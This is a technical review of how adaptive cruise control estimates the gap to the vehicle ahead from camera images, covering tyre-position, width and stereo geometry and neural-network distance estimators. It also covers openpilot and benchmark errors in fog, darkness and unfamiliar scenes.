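# Camera-based distance estimation in adaptive cruise control: failures in unfamiliar scenes and under small image perturbations

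## How does a camera tell cruise control how far away the next car is?

Adaptive cruise control (ACC) holds the speed the driver has set and slows the car to keep a gap to the vehicle ahead. Ordinary cruise control needs only the car's own speed, but ACC also needs the distance to the vehicle ahead and how fast that distance is changing. For a long time, radar was the usual source of both. Some systems now get them wholly or mainly from camera images, normally using a neural network to estimate the distance. A neural network is a program whose numerical settings come from training on many examples rather than from rules an engineer wrote.

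Cameras appeal largely because they are cheap. At BMW, Seyffarth (2011) argued in *Design and Analysis of an Image-based ACC Controller* that the sensor is the main cost of a driver-assistance system, and that a single cheap camera can also serve lane-departure warning, traffic-sign detection and forward-collision warning. He added that people manage the task by eye every day, including people without stereoscopic vision. But he acknowledged that the controller's most important inputs are the distance, speed and acceleration of the vehicle ahead, which are the quantities a camera measures worst and a radar measures best.

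### Gap, closing speed and time to collision

The ego vehicle is the car with the ACC system, and the lead vehicle is the one directly ahead in its lane. Distance headway is the bumper-to-bumper distance between them. Time headway is distance headway divided by the ego vehicle's speed, which gives the number of seconds the ego vehicle needs to reach the lead vehicle's current position. In the literature, "headway" alone can mean either quantity. Closing speed is ego speed minus lead speed, so it is positive when the gap is shrinking. Time to collision (TTC) is distance headway divided by closing speed.

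Suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), 45 m behind another car travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h). The time headway is 45/30 = 1.5 seconds. The closing speed is 5 m/s, so the time to collision (TTC) is 45/5 = 9 seconds.

Time headway and TTC can differ greatly. If both cars travel at 30 m/s with the same 45 m between them, the time headway is still 1.5 seconds, but the TTC is infinite because the gap is not shrinking. If the lead car is standing still, the closing speed is 30 m/s and the TTC drops to 1.5 seconds, the same as the time headway. TTC assumes that both cars keep their present speeds, so when the lead car is braking, the real time available is shorter than the TTC.

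### The control loop

*Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the cycle that an ACC system typically repeats many times a second. A perception module finds the lead vehicle in the camera image and estimates its distance and relative speed, sometimes by combining camera and radar data (sensor fusion). A planner then calculates how the ego vehicle's speed should change over the next few seconds. Many planners use model predictive control (MPC), which means they compute a whole plan under constraints, carry out only its first step, and plan again in the next cycle. A lower-level controller converts the planned speed into throttle or braking. The car's change in speed alters the gap to the lead vehicle, and the cycle repeats with a new camera image.

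Seyffarth gives the common rule for the planner's target gap, which is a fixed standstill distance plus a chosen time gap multiplied by the ego vehicle's speed. With a standstill distance of 4 m and a time gap of 1.5 seconds, the target at 30 m/s is 4 + 1.5 × 30 = 49 m. The ego vehicle in the example is therefore 4 m too close and still closing at 5 m/s, and both are reasons to slow down.

Designers limit how hard the controller can accelerate or brake. Seyffarth gives example limits of 1.2 m/s² for acceleration and 3 m/s² for braking, and explains that such limits keep the car controllable for the driver if the system reacts wrongly. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) gives limits of 2 m/s² and 3.5 m/s² for openpilot, the open-source driver-assistance software that most research in this field uses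 for its tests. These limits restrict how hard the car can accelerate on a false reading, but also how hard it can brake when a correct reading comes late. A separate function, automatic emergency braking (AEB), handles harder braking.

Different kinds of measurement error affect the feedback loop differently. Random noise makes the car speed up and brake needlessly, but filtering can reduce the noise. Delay can make the loop unstable. A constant offset is worse in one respect because, as Seyffarth points out, the controller cannot compensate for it. If the perception module always overestimates the distance by 5 m, the car settles 5 m too close to the lead vehicle, and every signal inside the loop looks normal.

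### What the driver must do, and which sensors cars carry

The industry's usual scale of driving automation runs from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full). ACC alone is Level 1. Adding automatic lane centring makes it a Level 2 system, the level at which Chen and colleagues place current commercial driver-assistance systems. Although a Level 2 car controls both speed and steering, the driver has to watch the road continuously and step in when something goes wrong, including when the car misjudges a distance. comma.ai, the company behind openpilot, warns in *What is openpilot?* that many factors can stop the software's ACC from working as intended, and that the driver is responsible for being in control at all times.

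Zhou and colleagues group current systems by sensor, listing Tesla's Autopilot and Subaru's EyeSight as camera-based, and openpilot and Apollo, the open driving platform from the Chinese company Baidu, as combining camera and radar. EyeSight is a well-known stereo system, with two forward-facing cameras side by side. The grouping is only a rough guide to any particular car, because it comes from the researchers rather than the manufacturers and one brand name can cover different hardware in different model years. The section on emergency braking and the driver covers whether adding radar prevents these failures.

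### Distance from the position of the tyres

Long before they used neural networks, engineers computed distance from a single image with basic geometry. In *Vision-based ACC with a single camera*, Stein, Mano and Shashua (2003) worked out how the camera's geometry limits how accurately distance and relative speed can be estimated, and drove a test vehicle with a one-camera ACC system over thousands of highway miles. That geometry still determines how much information about distance an image contains.

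Take a camera behind the windscreen at height H above a flat road, looking straight ahead. The horizon falls on one row of the image. A point on the road very far away appears just below that row, and a nearer point appears further down. By similar triangles, a point that appears y pixels below the horizon lies at the distance

Z = fH / y

where f is the focal length in pixels. (A lens with f = 740 renders an object as 740 pixels wide when the object is as wide as it is far away.) The point to look for is the place where the lead vehicle's tyres touch the road. The result is the distance from the camera, so the software still has to subtract the length of the bonnet to get the distance headway.

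The trouble is that y gets small quickly. Álvarez, Sotelo and colleagues (2009), in *Perception advances in outdoor vehicle detection for automatic cruise control*, used a camera with f = 740 at a height of 1.2 m, which makes fH equal to 888. A lead vehicle 45 m away then touches the road fewer than 20 pixels below the horizon, and one at 90 m fewer than 10. What happens if the software places the tyres one pixel too high or too low follows directly from the formula:

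| True distance | Pixels below the horizon | Estimate if one pixel too high | Estimate if one pixel too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 44.4 | 20.5 m | 19.6 m |
| 45 m | 19.7 | 47.4 m | 42.8 m |
| 90 m | 9.9 | 100.2 m | 81.7 m |

A one-pixel error shifts the distance estimate by about 2.4 m at 45 m and about 10 m at 90 m. Álvarez and colleagues derive the general rule that an error of n pixels shifts the estimate by roughly nZ²/(fH), so doubling the distance Z quadruples the error in metres. The table also shows an asymmetry that the approximate rule leaves out. An error towards the horizon makes the vehicle seem farther away by more than an equal error in the opposite direction makes it seem nearer, and overestimating the distance is the dangerous error.

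Álvarez and colleagues considered errors of 5% at 44 m and 10% at 90 m more than good enough for ACC. They have a point, since the error shrinks as the lead vehicle gets closer and the situation becomes more urgent. A camera with more pixels also helps, because doubling f halves the error. But their judgment applies to a one-pixel error on a flat road, in a system that first detected vehicles at 5 to 40 m and then tracked them out to 60 or 70 m.

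Distance estimates can be wrong even when the software locates the tyres correctly. *Estimating distance to an object using a sequence of images* (Stein, Ferencz and Avni, 2007), a patent application for Mobileye, a supplier of camera-based driver assistance, names a misplaced horizon and a road that is not a plane as two further sources of error. If the camera tips by a tenth of a degree, the horizon moves by about 1.3 pixels in the example above, which alone causes an error of 10 m or more at 90 m. Braking tips the nose of the car down, which shifts the whole scene up in the image. Software that still measures from the old horizon row then finds the lead vehicle's tyres too close to that row and computes too large a distance, just as the car is slowing for an obstacle. A road that climbs ahead of the car has the same effect. *A New Way of Estimating Distances to Foregoing Vehicles*, a conference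 paper on one-camera ACC, likewise found that accuracy depends heavily on the shape of the road and on the true distance.

Engineers therefore re-estimate the horizon from frame to frame. The patent application suggests using the point where the lane markings converge, or the car's own motion computed from the images. *Real time vehicle distance estimation using single view geometry* (Ali, 2020) also recovers the horizon from the lane boundaries. These corrections work as long as there are lane markings to detect.

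### Distance from width, and from two cameras

Software can also calculate the distance from the lead vehicle's apparent width. A vehicle W metres wide that appears w pixels wide is at Z = fW/w. This formula does not involve the horizon, so a pitching car or a sloping road hardly affects the result. However, it requires W, which differs a great deal among motorcycles, cars and trucks. A system that assumes a width of 2 m for a car that is 1.8 m wide overestimates every distance by 11%. Stein, Ferencz and Avni combine the two methods. They estimate the vehicle's true width over many frames with a Kalman filter, which updates a running estimate a little with every new measurement. Because the car's width does not change, the errors average out. The software then calculates the distance from the smoothed width and the apparent width in the current frame.

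Stereo cameras can measure distance without assuming a flat road or knowing the vehicle's width. Two cameras a distance B apart see the same vehicle at slightly different horizontal positions in their images. This difference, called the disparity, gives the distance to the vehicle, Z = fB/disparity, where f is the focal length. The cameras must be precisely aligned, and B is small because both have to fit behind one windscreen.

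Each of these formulas multiplies the focal length by a real length and divides by a number of pixels. A one-pixel error therefore changes the distance estimate by about Z² divided by the product of the focal length and the real length, so a longer real length makes the error smaller. With f = 740 and a vehicle at 45 m, measuring one pixel too few adds 2.4 m for a camera height of 1.2 m, 1.6 m for a vehicle width of 1.8 m, and 9.5 m for a stereo spacing of 35 cm. Stereo systems make up for their short spacing by matching the two images to a small fraction of a pixel.

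### Why speed is harder than distance

Álvarez and colleagues remark that relative speed is the really important measurement for ACC. A gap of 45 m is comfortable or alarming depending on how fast it is closing. But Seyffarth notes that a camera cannot measure speed directly. Software has to infer it from changes between images.

The obvious way is to estimate the distance twice and divide the difference by the time between the two estimates. Li, Tseng and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Driving With Perception Uncertainties*, give the formula for what this does to the noise. If the two distance estimates have the standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ (their typical errors) and the interval between them is Δt, the variance of the speed estimate is

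(σ₁² + σ₂²) / Δt²

Closing speed can be estimated by subtracting one distance estimate from another and dividing by the time between them. The difference contains the errors of both estimates, and dividing by a short time magnifies them. In the running example, a gap of about 45 m shrinks by half a metre in a tenth of a second, so the true closing speed is 5 m/s. If each distance has a typical error of 1 m, the difference has a typical error of about 1.4 m and the speed estimate has one of about 14 m/s, which makes it useless. Over a full second, the same distance errors produce a speed error of about 1.4 m/s, which is tolerable.

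The formula assumes the two errors are unrelated, but in practice they are often correlated. Consecutive images look alike, so a system that overestimates the distance by 2 m in one frame will probably do so in the next, and a steady error cancels out in the subtraction. This makes the computed speed less noisy than the formula predicts, but an error that drifts does not cancel out. If the estimated distance grows by 2 m over one second while the true gap stays the same, the computed speed is identical to that of a lead vehicle pulling away at 2 m/s, and the planner may accelerate in response.

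A better method uses the growth of the image. If the lead vehicle's apparent width has grown by the fraction s over the interval Δt, the closing speed is Zs/Δt, where Z is the current distance. Time to collision (TTC) is Z divided by the closing speed, so Z cancels and TTC = Δt/s. This calculation requires no estimate of the distance or the vehicle's width. In the example, the lead vehicle was 50 m away a second ago and is 45 m away now, so its image has grown by 11%. The time to collision is 1/0.11, or about 9 seconds, as found earlier.

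The growth is tiny over short intervals, however. With f = 740 and a vehicle 1.8 m wide, the image at 45 m is about 30 pixels across, and in a twentieth of a second it grows by roughly a sixth of a pixel. A longer interval makes the growth easier to measure but assumes that nobody accelerates in the meantime. Álvarez and colleagues take the best compromise from Stein, Mano and Shashua:

Δt = √(2Z²e / (fWa))

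Here e is the error in measuring the change of size, in pixels, and a is the acceleration. With e = 0.1 pixel and a = 1 m/s², the best interval at 45 m is a little over half a second, and the two sources of error together come to about 0.55 m/s. At 90 m both figures double. With no acceleration the formula gives an infinite interval, so Álvarez and colleagues cap it at 1.8 seconds. An average over the last 1.8 seconds is, in effect, nearly a second old. If the lead vehicle has been braking at 6 m/s² throughout, the estimate lags behind the true closing speed by more than 5 m/s. A longer interval makes the speed estimate less jittery but more delayed, and every camera-based system has to compromise between the two.

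### What a neural network does instead

A learned regressor is trained to predict a number, here the distance in metres, without using the formulas. Li and colleagues' paper uses a very simple version. Two cameras, at the left and right of the windscreen, each supply a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. A convolutional network, which looks for the same small visual patterns all over an image, condenses each image into a list of 1,280 numbers. A smaller network uses both lists to estimate the distance headway (the gap to the car ahead) and the uncertainty of that estimate. Li and colleagues run several such networks side by side as a deep ensemble. A later section discusses the ensemble's value as a warning signal.

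Engineers train the network by showing it images with the true distances and adjusting its settings step by step until its outputs match. The true distances are known exactly in a simulator, but on a real road another instrument has to measure them. Nobody tells the network to use horizons, tyres or disparity, so it learns to estimate distance from whatever features happened to predict it well in the training images.

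A network can use many cues at once, and nobody has to specify in advance what the back of a van looks like. But its errors are hard to predict. Li and colleagues write the true distance as the network's estimate plus an error that is itself a function of the image. With Z = fH/y, an engineer can calculate that a one-pixel error shifts the estimate by 2.4 m at 45 m, whatever the colour of the car, but there is no equivalent calculation for the network. Its error on one image is a guide to its error on another only to the extent that the two are alike in the ways that affect its estimate, and those ways are hard to find out. Ali makes a related practical objection that learned distance estimators need huge amounts of data and are hard to keep accurate from one setting to another. The network is also still limited by geometry, because training cannot add information to the image if a lead vehicle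 at 90 m occupies only a handful of pixels.

### openpilot and its simulators

Most of the experiments use openpilot, which runs on a small device with its own cameras. The owner connects the device to an ordinary car, and on certain models it replaces the manufacturer's ACC. Chen and colleagues count more than 300 supported car models and over 100 million miles driven, and comma.ai reported 20,000 users in July 2025. Researchers favour openpilot because they can run the real software, feed it images and record what each part does. According to Zhou and colleagues, it is the only production Level 2 system with open source code. Experiments on openpilot alone cannot show how far the results carry over to closed systems such as Tesla's.

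Supercombo, the network that Zhou and colleagues studied, is built around an EfficientNet-B2 convolutional network. It takes in camera images and some information about the car's state and local traffic conventions, and produces 6,472 numbers in one pass. These describe the lane lines, the lead vehicles and the car's own movement, among other things, so lead distance is only a small part of the output.

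The software has changed quickly since. In its default "Chill" mode, openpilot uses a classical ACC policy, in which a planner responds to the lead vehicle's estimated distance and speed. In "Experimental" mode, a network produces the acceleration end to end, without passing an explicit lead estimate to a separate planner. *openpilot 0.10* (comma.ai, 2025) announced a new training method but kept the lead-based policy for Chill mode, with plans to replace it later. *openpilot 0.11* (comma.ai, 2026) described a network that still predicts lane lines, road edges and the lead car, but the end-to-end policy ignores these predictions, apart from a fallback that uses the lead car. The company also reported that users of its test versions now prefer Experimental mode. The published attacks and failures concern the lead estimate, so they apply most directly to Chill mode and older versions. An end-to-end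 network has no distance reading to corrupt, but it still computes its acceleration from the same pixels.

Testing crashes on real roads is dangerous, so researchers connect openpilot to a driving simulator, usually CARLA, which renders near-realistic camera images of a virtual road. openpilot processes the images and issues commands, the simulator moves the virtual car, and the next image shows the result. This set-up is called "closed-loop", unlike a test that only compares the network's output with the correct values for recorded images. Chen and colleagues used a different simulator, MetaDrive, because CARLA was incompatible with openpilot 0.9.7, the version they tested. comma.ai's standard link to CARLA has no radar, as Zhou and colleagues point out, and none of the usual safety functions such as AEB. Unless researchers add them, a simulated openpilot car depends more on its camera than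 many real ones do, which affects how to read many of the results.

### Unfamiliar scenes and deliberate changes

Distance networks have particular trouble with two kinds of input. The first is an out-of-distribution (OOD) scene, which is unlike the scenes in the network's training data. Li and colleagues describe OOD data as following a different statistical distribution from the training data, and say that a network's behaviour on such data is even less predictable than usual. Whether a scene is OOD depends on the training set as much as on the scene. For example, a snow-covered motorway is OOD for a network trained only on images from California, but not for one trained on images from Norway.

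A scene that is unfamiliar to the model can look ordinary to a human driver. Until version 0.10, comma.ai filtered out 78% of the low-speed frames in stop-and-go traffic when training openpilot's lead-car output, so cars stopped in a queue were much rarer in the training data than on the road. The new filter still left out 52%, but the company reported a significant improvement in detecting stopped cars, which it also checked in 25 CARLA scenarios.

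An adversarial perturbation is a change to the image chosen to make the network's output wrong. In the basic form, the attacker looks for the change that pushes the estimated distance furthest from the true distance, within a limit on the change's size or visibility. An adversarial patch is a perturbation confined to one region of the image or to one physical surface. Zhou and colleagues assume an attacker who can intercept and alter the camera's images inside the system, and who wants to cause a forward collision that neither the driver nor the safety functions prevent. Chen and colleagues assume an attacker who can place a patch on the back of the lead vehicle or on the road. These attackers have very different levels of access, and an attack's results mean little unless the reader knows which level it assumes.

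An image with a patch on it is technically also unlike the training data, so the two categories overlap, but they differ in how the bad input arises. OOD scenes arise unintentionally, from weather, roadworks, an odd vehicle or a gap in the training set. Somebody has to search for an adversarial perturbation, usually with a computer that tries many candidates and keeps the ones that increase the error. Driving millions of ordinary miles gives some idea of how often a system meets scenes it can't handle, because those scenes occur in normal traffic. It reveals very little about perturbations, since an attacker needs only one input that works and is free to choose it. A successful attack in the laboratory proves that a bad input exists, but doesn't show how often a driver would meet anything similar.

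## Why do distance estimates fail in unfamiliar scenes?

A scene is unfamiliar to a distance network when the image features it learned to rely on no longer correspond to the same distances. In *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025) use the standard terms "semantic shift" for the appearance of new kinds of object and "covariate shift" for changes in how familiar things look, such as those caused by fog or darkness. Distance estimates can also fail when the geometry between camera and road changes, or when familiar things appear in a combination that was rare in training.

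The direction of the error matters as much as its size. An estimate that is too short makes the car brake unnecessarily, while one that is too long makes it follow too closely or brake late. If the network misses the vehicle ahead, ACC accelerates towards the set speed.

### The cues one network used

In *How do neural networks see depth in single images?*, van Dijk and de Croon (2019) altered the images given to a network called MonoDepth and measured how its output changed. MonoDepth estimates a distance for every pixel of a single image and was trained on KITTI, a widely used collection of driving recordings from Karlsruhe.

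One experiment tested a distance-estimation network by pasting cars cut from KITTI images into free lanes in other images, at one to three times their original distance. When both the car's size and its position in the image changed as they would in reality, the estimates stayed close to correct. When only the vertical position changed, the estimates still changed with it, but they were slightly too high and more scattered. When only the size changed and the tyres stayed on the same row of the image, the estimated distance did not change.

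MonoDepth had therefore learned something close to the tyre-position formula, Z = fH/y, and made very little use of the width formula, Z = fW/w. Tyre position is a shortcut cue, a feature that predicts the right answer throughout the training data but not in general. KITTI's camera always sits at the same height above mostly flat roads, so training did not penalise the network for ignoring size.

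Other alterations to the images showed what the network needed to detect an obstacle. Removing colour hardly mattered, raising the average error only from 12.4% to 13.0%, but painting every object in one flat colour raised it to as much as 24.4%. A car with its middle removed still appeared almost whole in the network's distance estimates, as long as its bottom and side edges remained. The network also detected a plain black triangle on the road and placed it at the distance of its lowest point.

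A depth-estimation network trained on KITTI failed to detect a fridge and a dog inserted into road images. Its depth map showed only flat road where they stood. When van Dijk and de Croon drew a dark shadow under each, both appeared, although the fridge showed up only as high as the gap between its two doors. Nearly every car in KITTI has a dark shadow beneath it, and the network had learned to rely on that shadow's edge.

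These experiments are now dated and, as van Dijk and de Croon point out, covered only one network and one dataset. Later networks seem to use more cues. *Towards Explainability in Monocular Depth Estimation* (2023) reports tentative signs that MiDaS, a newer depth network, had partly learned to use relative size. *DepthCues* (2024) tested large vision models on six cues that people use, including elevation, size and perspective, and found them more developed in newer models, with Depth Anything V2 ranking highest. Such a test shows that a network holds information about a cue, but not which cue it follows when two disagree, which the experiments with pasted cars measured.

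The type of network matters too. According to *A Study on the Generality of Neural Network Structures* (2023), convolutional depth networks rely on texture, while transformers, which relate distant parts of an image to each other, rely more on shape and perform better on new datasets. *Deep Digging into the Generalization of Self-Supervised Monocular Depth Estimation* (2022) found the same contrast. When the researchers repainted images in the texture of other pictures, the convolutional networks' depth maps became unrecognisable. The openpilot network that Zhou and colleagues studied and Li and colleagues' distance estimator are both built around convolutional networks, though neither was part of these tests.

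### Fire engines, trailers and overturned lorries

An unfamiliar object can make the size cue or the road-contact cue unreliable, or cause detection to fail. *GVDepth* (2024) notes that the size cue works only if the network knows the object's true size. Suppose a network treats everything ahead as a car 1.8 m wide. If a fire engine 2.5 m wide is 45 m away, the network will estimate its distance as 32 m. For a motorcycle 0.8 m wide, also 45 m away, the estimate will be 101 m, which is dangerously long.

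The road-contact cue fails when the lowest visible edge of the object is not on the road. If that edge is at height h and the camera at height H, the tyre-position formula gives

estimated distance = Z × H / (H − h)

With the camera at 1.2 m, a trailer whose lowest visible edge is 0.6 m above the road appears at twice its true distance, so a trailer 45 m away appears to be 90 m away. If the edge is 1 m up, the same trailer appears to be 270 m away. If the edge is at camera height, it lies on the horizon and the formula gives no finite distance. A network that also uses size will do better, but one that behaves like MonoDepth will not. Even when the wheels are visible, the estimate can be 2 or 3 m too long, because a trailer's rear axle may sit that far in front of its rear end, which is the part the ego vehicle would hit.

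An overturned lorry does touch the road, but along a side or roof that looks nothing like the back of a vehicle. It may have no tyres on the ground and no dark gap underneath. The fridge experiment suggests that the most likely error is that the network misses the lorry and treats its pale surface as road or sky.

### Slopes, pitch and camera height

A network that relies on vertical position to estimate distance must account for where the horizon is. Van Dijk and de Croon tested whether MonoDepth infers the horizon from each image or uses a fixed camera angle, and found that it only partly corrects for changes in the horizon. In ordinary KITTI images, the horizon implied by the depth map moved by about 6 pixels for every 10 that the true horizon moved. When they imitated larger tilts of 2 to 3 degrees by cropping the images at different heights, it moved by about 7 pixels for every 10. The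 correction for sideways camera tilt was similarly partial.

The remaining error is large at the distances ACC works with. For the camera from the previous section, with f = 740 and a height of 1.2 m, braking that tips the nose down by one degree moves the scene up by 13 pixels. If the network corrects for 60% of that shift, about 5 pixels remain, and the network estimates 61 m for a lead vehicle that is 45 m away. The estimate is also too long when the road climbs and too short when it drops away.

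Camera height is a harder case because a single image contains little direct evidence of it. In *CHARM3R*, Kumar, Guo and colleagues (2025) used 25,000 simulated images, all from a camera at car height, to train networks that locate vehicles in three dimensions. They then tested the networks on images from cameras 0.70 m lower and 0.76 m higher. GUP Net's mean distance error went from almost zero to +0.53 m with the lower camera and −0.63 m with the higher one. A vehicle at the same distance appears further down in the image from a higher camera, so the network estimates a shorter distance.

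These are means of signed errors, so overestimates and underestimates partly cancel. The detection score, which counts a vehicle only if the predicted box overlaps the true one by at least 70%, better reflects the loss of accuracy. It fell from 54 to 9 with the lower camera and to 7 with the higher one. Substituting the true distances raised these scores to 35 and 39, so distance was the largest single source of error.

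GUP Net's estimates shifted in the direction expected from the 2019 finding, but by much less than if the network had used vertical position alone. Raising the camera from 1.5 m to 2.26 m would make such a network underestimate every distance by a third, or by 15 m at 45 m. The smaller shift suggests that GUP Net also used cues that do not depend on camera height, such as apparent size.

Kumar and colleagues also computed distance from the point where the vehicle meets the ground, using the new camera height. These estimates erred in the opposite direction, by −0.80 m with the lower camera and +0.55 m with the higher. Their proof that the error must go in this direction is weak, because it drops the term ΔH/z (the height change divided by the distance) as negligible but keeps H/z, which is of a similar size. With both terms kept, the formula returns the exact distance. The measured error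 more likely comes from the network misplacing the contact point in images from an unfamiliar height. Averaging the two estimates cancels most of the mean error, but the detection scores recover only to 19 and 27, against 71 and 62 for networks trained at those heights. *Generalizing Monocular 3D Object Detection* (2025), which presents the same method, states that it does not fully solve the problem.

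### Fog, rain, darkness and dirt

Bad weather and darkness remove information from the image. In fog, an object's contrast falls exponentially with distance, and visibility is commonly defined as the distance at which only 5% of the contrast remains. A lead vehicle 45 m away therefore keeps 26% of its contrast when visibility is 100 m, and 7% when visibility is 50 m. The dark edge under the car fades with everything else. Low contrast is also a natural sign of great distance, so a network that has learned this cue would tend to overestimate the distance to a car in fog.

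At night the tail lights may be the clearest part of the lead vehicle. They sit well above the road, so a network that mistakes them for the vehicle's lowest edge overestimates the distance, as it does with a high trailer. Glare and dirt can hide a vehicle completely. *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion* (2025) reviews earlier experiments in which dirt, raindrops and fog in the camera's view significantly degraded the performance of networks that map a car's surroundings.

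When an image contains little information about distance, a network trained to minimise squared error tends towards the average distance in similar training images, because that estimate minimises its expected error. If that average is 40 m, the network will overestimate the distance to a car 15 m ahead in heavy spray and underestimate the distance to one 80 m ahead. *ROVR-Open-Dataset* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a related pattern at night and in rain, where low contrast led networks to produce depth maps with little structure or variation.

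Distance estimates sometimes fail because weather completely blocks the camera's view. *RAF* (2026) sorts the 58 sequences of K-Radar, a set of real drives in varied weather, by how much of the camera image the weather blocked. The view was clear in 21 sequences, partly blocked in 28, and completely blocked in 9. No objects were visible in those 9, so a camera-only system could only guess at distances. K-Radar's collectors sought out bad weather, so these counts can't be used to estimate how often this happens in ordinary driving.

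### Familiar things in rare combinations

A scene can be unfamiliar because it combines familiar things in a rare way, such as a stationary car in a motorway lane or a car riding on a transporter. The network may recognise the car on the transporter, but its tyres are a metre or two above the road, so the vertical-position cue places it much too far away. The cues in such scenes are intact, but their usual relation to each other or to distance no longer holds.

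Distance estimates can also fail in empty scenes. *TRIDE* (2025), which estimates depth from camera and radar data, reports poor results in scenes without prominent objects, because the network has nothing to use as a reference. Guo and colleagues found that networks underestimated the distance of far-off structures on open roads, where long distances were more common than in the training data. In cluttered city streets, the networks detected objects, but their distance estimates were off by a factor of 1.5 to 2.

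### How large are the measured errors?

Most recent measurements use the mean relative error, which is the difference between estimated and true distance divided by the true distance, averaged over the pixels of an image. A 10% error at 45 m is 4.5 m. In *OpenDepth*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared their network with more than a dozen others. None of the networks had trained on the test datasets. Depth Anything V2 is a foundation model, a large network trained on a very broad collection of images, and Depth Anything-AC is a version adapted to adverse conditions.

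| Test images | Weather or darkness | Depth Anything V2 | Depth Anything-AC | OpenDepth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | none (mostly fair weather) | 8.3% | 8.3% | 6.3% |
| nuScenes, night | real | 20.0% | 19.8% | 14.5% |
| RobotCar, night | real | 23.9% | 22.7% | 17.0% |
| DrivingStereo, cloudy | real | 15.1% | 14.9% | 12.5% |
| DrivingStereo, rain | real | 12.5% | 12.5% | 9.7% |
| DrivingStereo, fog | real | 10.3% | 10.3% | 8.5% |
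| KITTI-C, dark | simulated | 13.0% | 13.0% | 12.6% |
| KITTI-C, snow | simulated | 11.5% | 11.4% | 11.7% |

All three networks had more than twice as much error on real night images as on KITTI. The effect of weather is less clear, because errors were lower in fog than in cloudy conditions. The DrivingStereo weather subsets evidently differ in more than weather, perhaps in their roads or distances.

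These figures also make the estimates look more accurate than they would be in ACC, because Zhang and colleagues adjusted each estimate to fit the true distances in that image as closely as possible before scoring it. A network that put everything at twice its true distance would get a perfect score, but an ACC system using it would follow at half the intended gap. The figures are also averages over the whole image, including buildings and road surface, so they don't measure the error for the lead vehicle specifically.

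KITTI-C comes from RoboDepth, a 2023 benchmark that adds digital darkness, snow, blur and noise to fair-weather photographs. Its simulated darkness raised Depth Anything V2's error to 13%, while real night images produced errors of 20% or more. The cameras and cities also differ, so darkness may not explain the whole gap, but there was no reason to expect the real figure from the simulated result. *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (2025) uses a different benchmark, also called KITTI-C, with simulated rain, fog and strong sunlight. The camera-height results come entirely from the CARLA simulator. *Evaluating Robustness of Monocular Depth Estimation with Procedural Scene Perturbations* (Nugent, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tests changes of object, camera, material and lighting in computer-generated scenes.

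Software that adds simulated fog to an image needs each pixel's distance to calculate how much fog to add there. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) takes those distances from Depth Pro, itself a network that estimates depth from one image. If Depth Pro overestimates an object's distance, the object gets too much fog, and the test images then contain the kind of error the test is meant to detect.

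Researchers accept these compromises because real data are scarce. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that Foggy Driving, an established test set, has 101 images. The DENSE dataset is much larger, with about 12,000 samples from northern Europe, and includes real fog at visibilities of 20 to 100 m.

Guo and colleagues measured errors without fitting each estimate to the true distances, at least for the networks that output metres. Their ROVR dataset has about 200,000 frames from highways, country roads and cities in North America, Europe and Asia, with distances from lidar, which measures range with laser pulses. They scored distances from 1 to 80 m. The network VA-DepthNet, trained and tested on KITTI, had a mean relative error of 5% and a root-mean-square error, which gives large mistakes extra weight, of 2.0 m. On ROVR, its errors rose to about 60% and 14 to 15 m. Two other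 KITTI-trained networks did equally badly.

A production car should do better, because its manufacturer trains the network for the camera in the car. Guo and colleagues tested with a different lens, image format and mounting as well as different scenery, and they attribute part of the drop in accuracy to assumptions about the camera learned from KITTI. ROVR Labs, the company behind the dataset, paid for the work and has an interest in showing that older datasets fall short. Still, the result shows that a 5% error on a standard benchmark does not predict the error in a different set-up.

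Only a few small tests report distance errors in metres for a nearby vehicle or obstacle. *Physics-Grounded Monocular Vehicle Distance Estimation Using Standardized License Plate Typography* (2026) found that the first version of Depth Anything was wrong by 1.87 m on average at 10 m. The test used a single sequence under an overcast sky, and it came from researchers promoting a rival method. In *Vision-based Perception for Autonomous Vehicles in Obstacle Avoidance Scenarios* (2025), MiDaS was wrong by 5.35 m at 15 m and Depth Anything V2 by 0.37 m.

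Neither test shows how large the error is at 45 to 90 m, the range at which ACC has to begin reacting on a motorway. *MapAnything* (2025) found that the error in metres grew roughly in proportion to distance, but its evaluation excluded vehicles.

### Would more data solve the problem?

Makers of camera-based systems can reply that these failures come from small datasets, and that data from a large fleet, or a foundation model's training data, will eventually cover everything. Part of the evidence supports them. VA-DepthNet's error on ROVR fell from about 60% to 18% when Guo and colleagues trained it on ROVR's own images. Only 11% of those images showed night scenes and 4% showed rain, yet VA-DepthNet's error was 18% in normal conditions, 17% at night and 17% in rain. A second network, DCDepth, showed the same pattern. Guo and colleagues report noticeable losses at night and in rain, but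 the only large increase in their figures is for a third network, IEBins, whose error rose from 21% to 29% in rain. A modest share of relevant examples may be enough for ordinary darkness and for moderate rain, the kind in most of ROVR's rain images. Similarly, comma.ai's system got better at detecting stopped cars after the company stopped filtering so many of them out of its training data.

Size and breadth alone helped much less. Depth Anything-AC, despite its special adaptation, improved on Depth Anything V2 by 0.2 percentage points on nuScenes at night. OpenDepth did far better after fine-tuning on only 79,000 depth-labelled images, but it started from a large image-editing model, so its result doesn't show that large-scale pretraining is unhelpful. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Always Clear Depth*, trained on artificially generated bad-weather images and reported gains of about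 2.5% over an earlier method at night and in rain.

On ROVR, four foundation models that estimate distance in metres without further training did worse than ordinary networks trained on ROVR. The best of them, UniDepth v2, came within 25% of the true distance for 65% of pixels in normal conditions, compared with 85 to 89% for the trained networks. Its mean relative error was 176%. Because an underestimate can never exceed 100%, the distances for a minority of pixels must have been enormously overestimated. A version of Depth Anything V2 tuned on KITTI had a mean error of almost 400%. Such a large error suggests a mismatch between model and camera as much as difficult scenes, and a manufacturer could correct much of it by calibration. Still, it weakens the claim that foundation models can estimate distances in metres reliably without adjustment.

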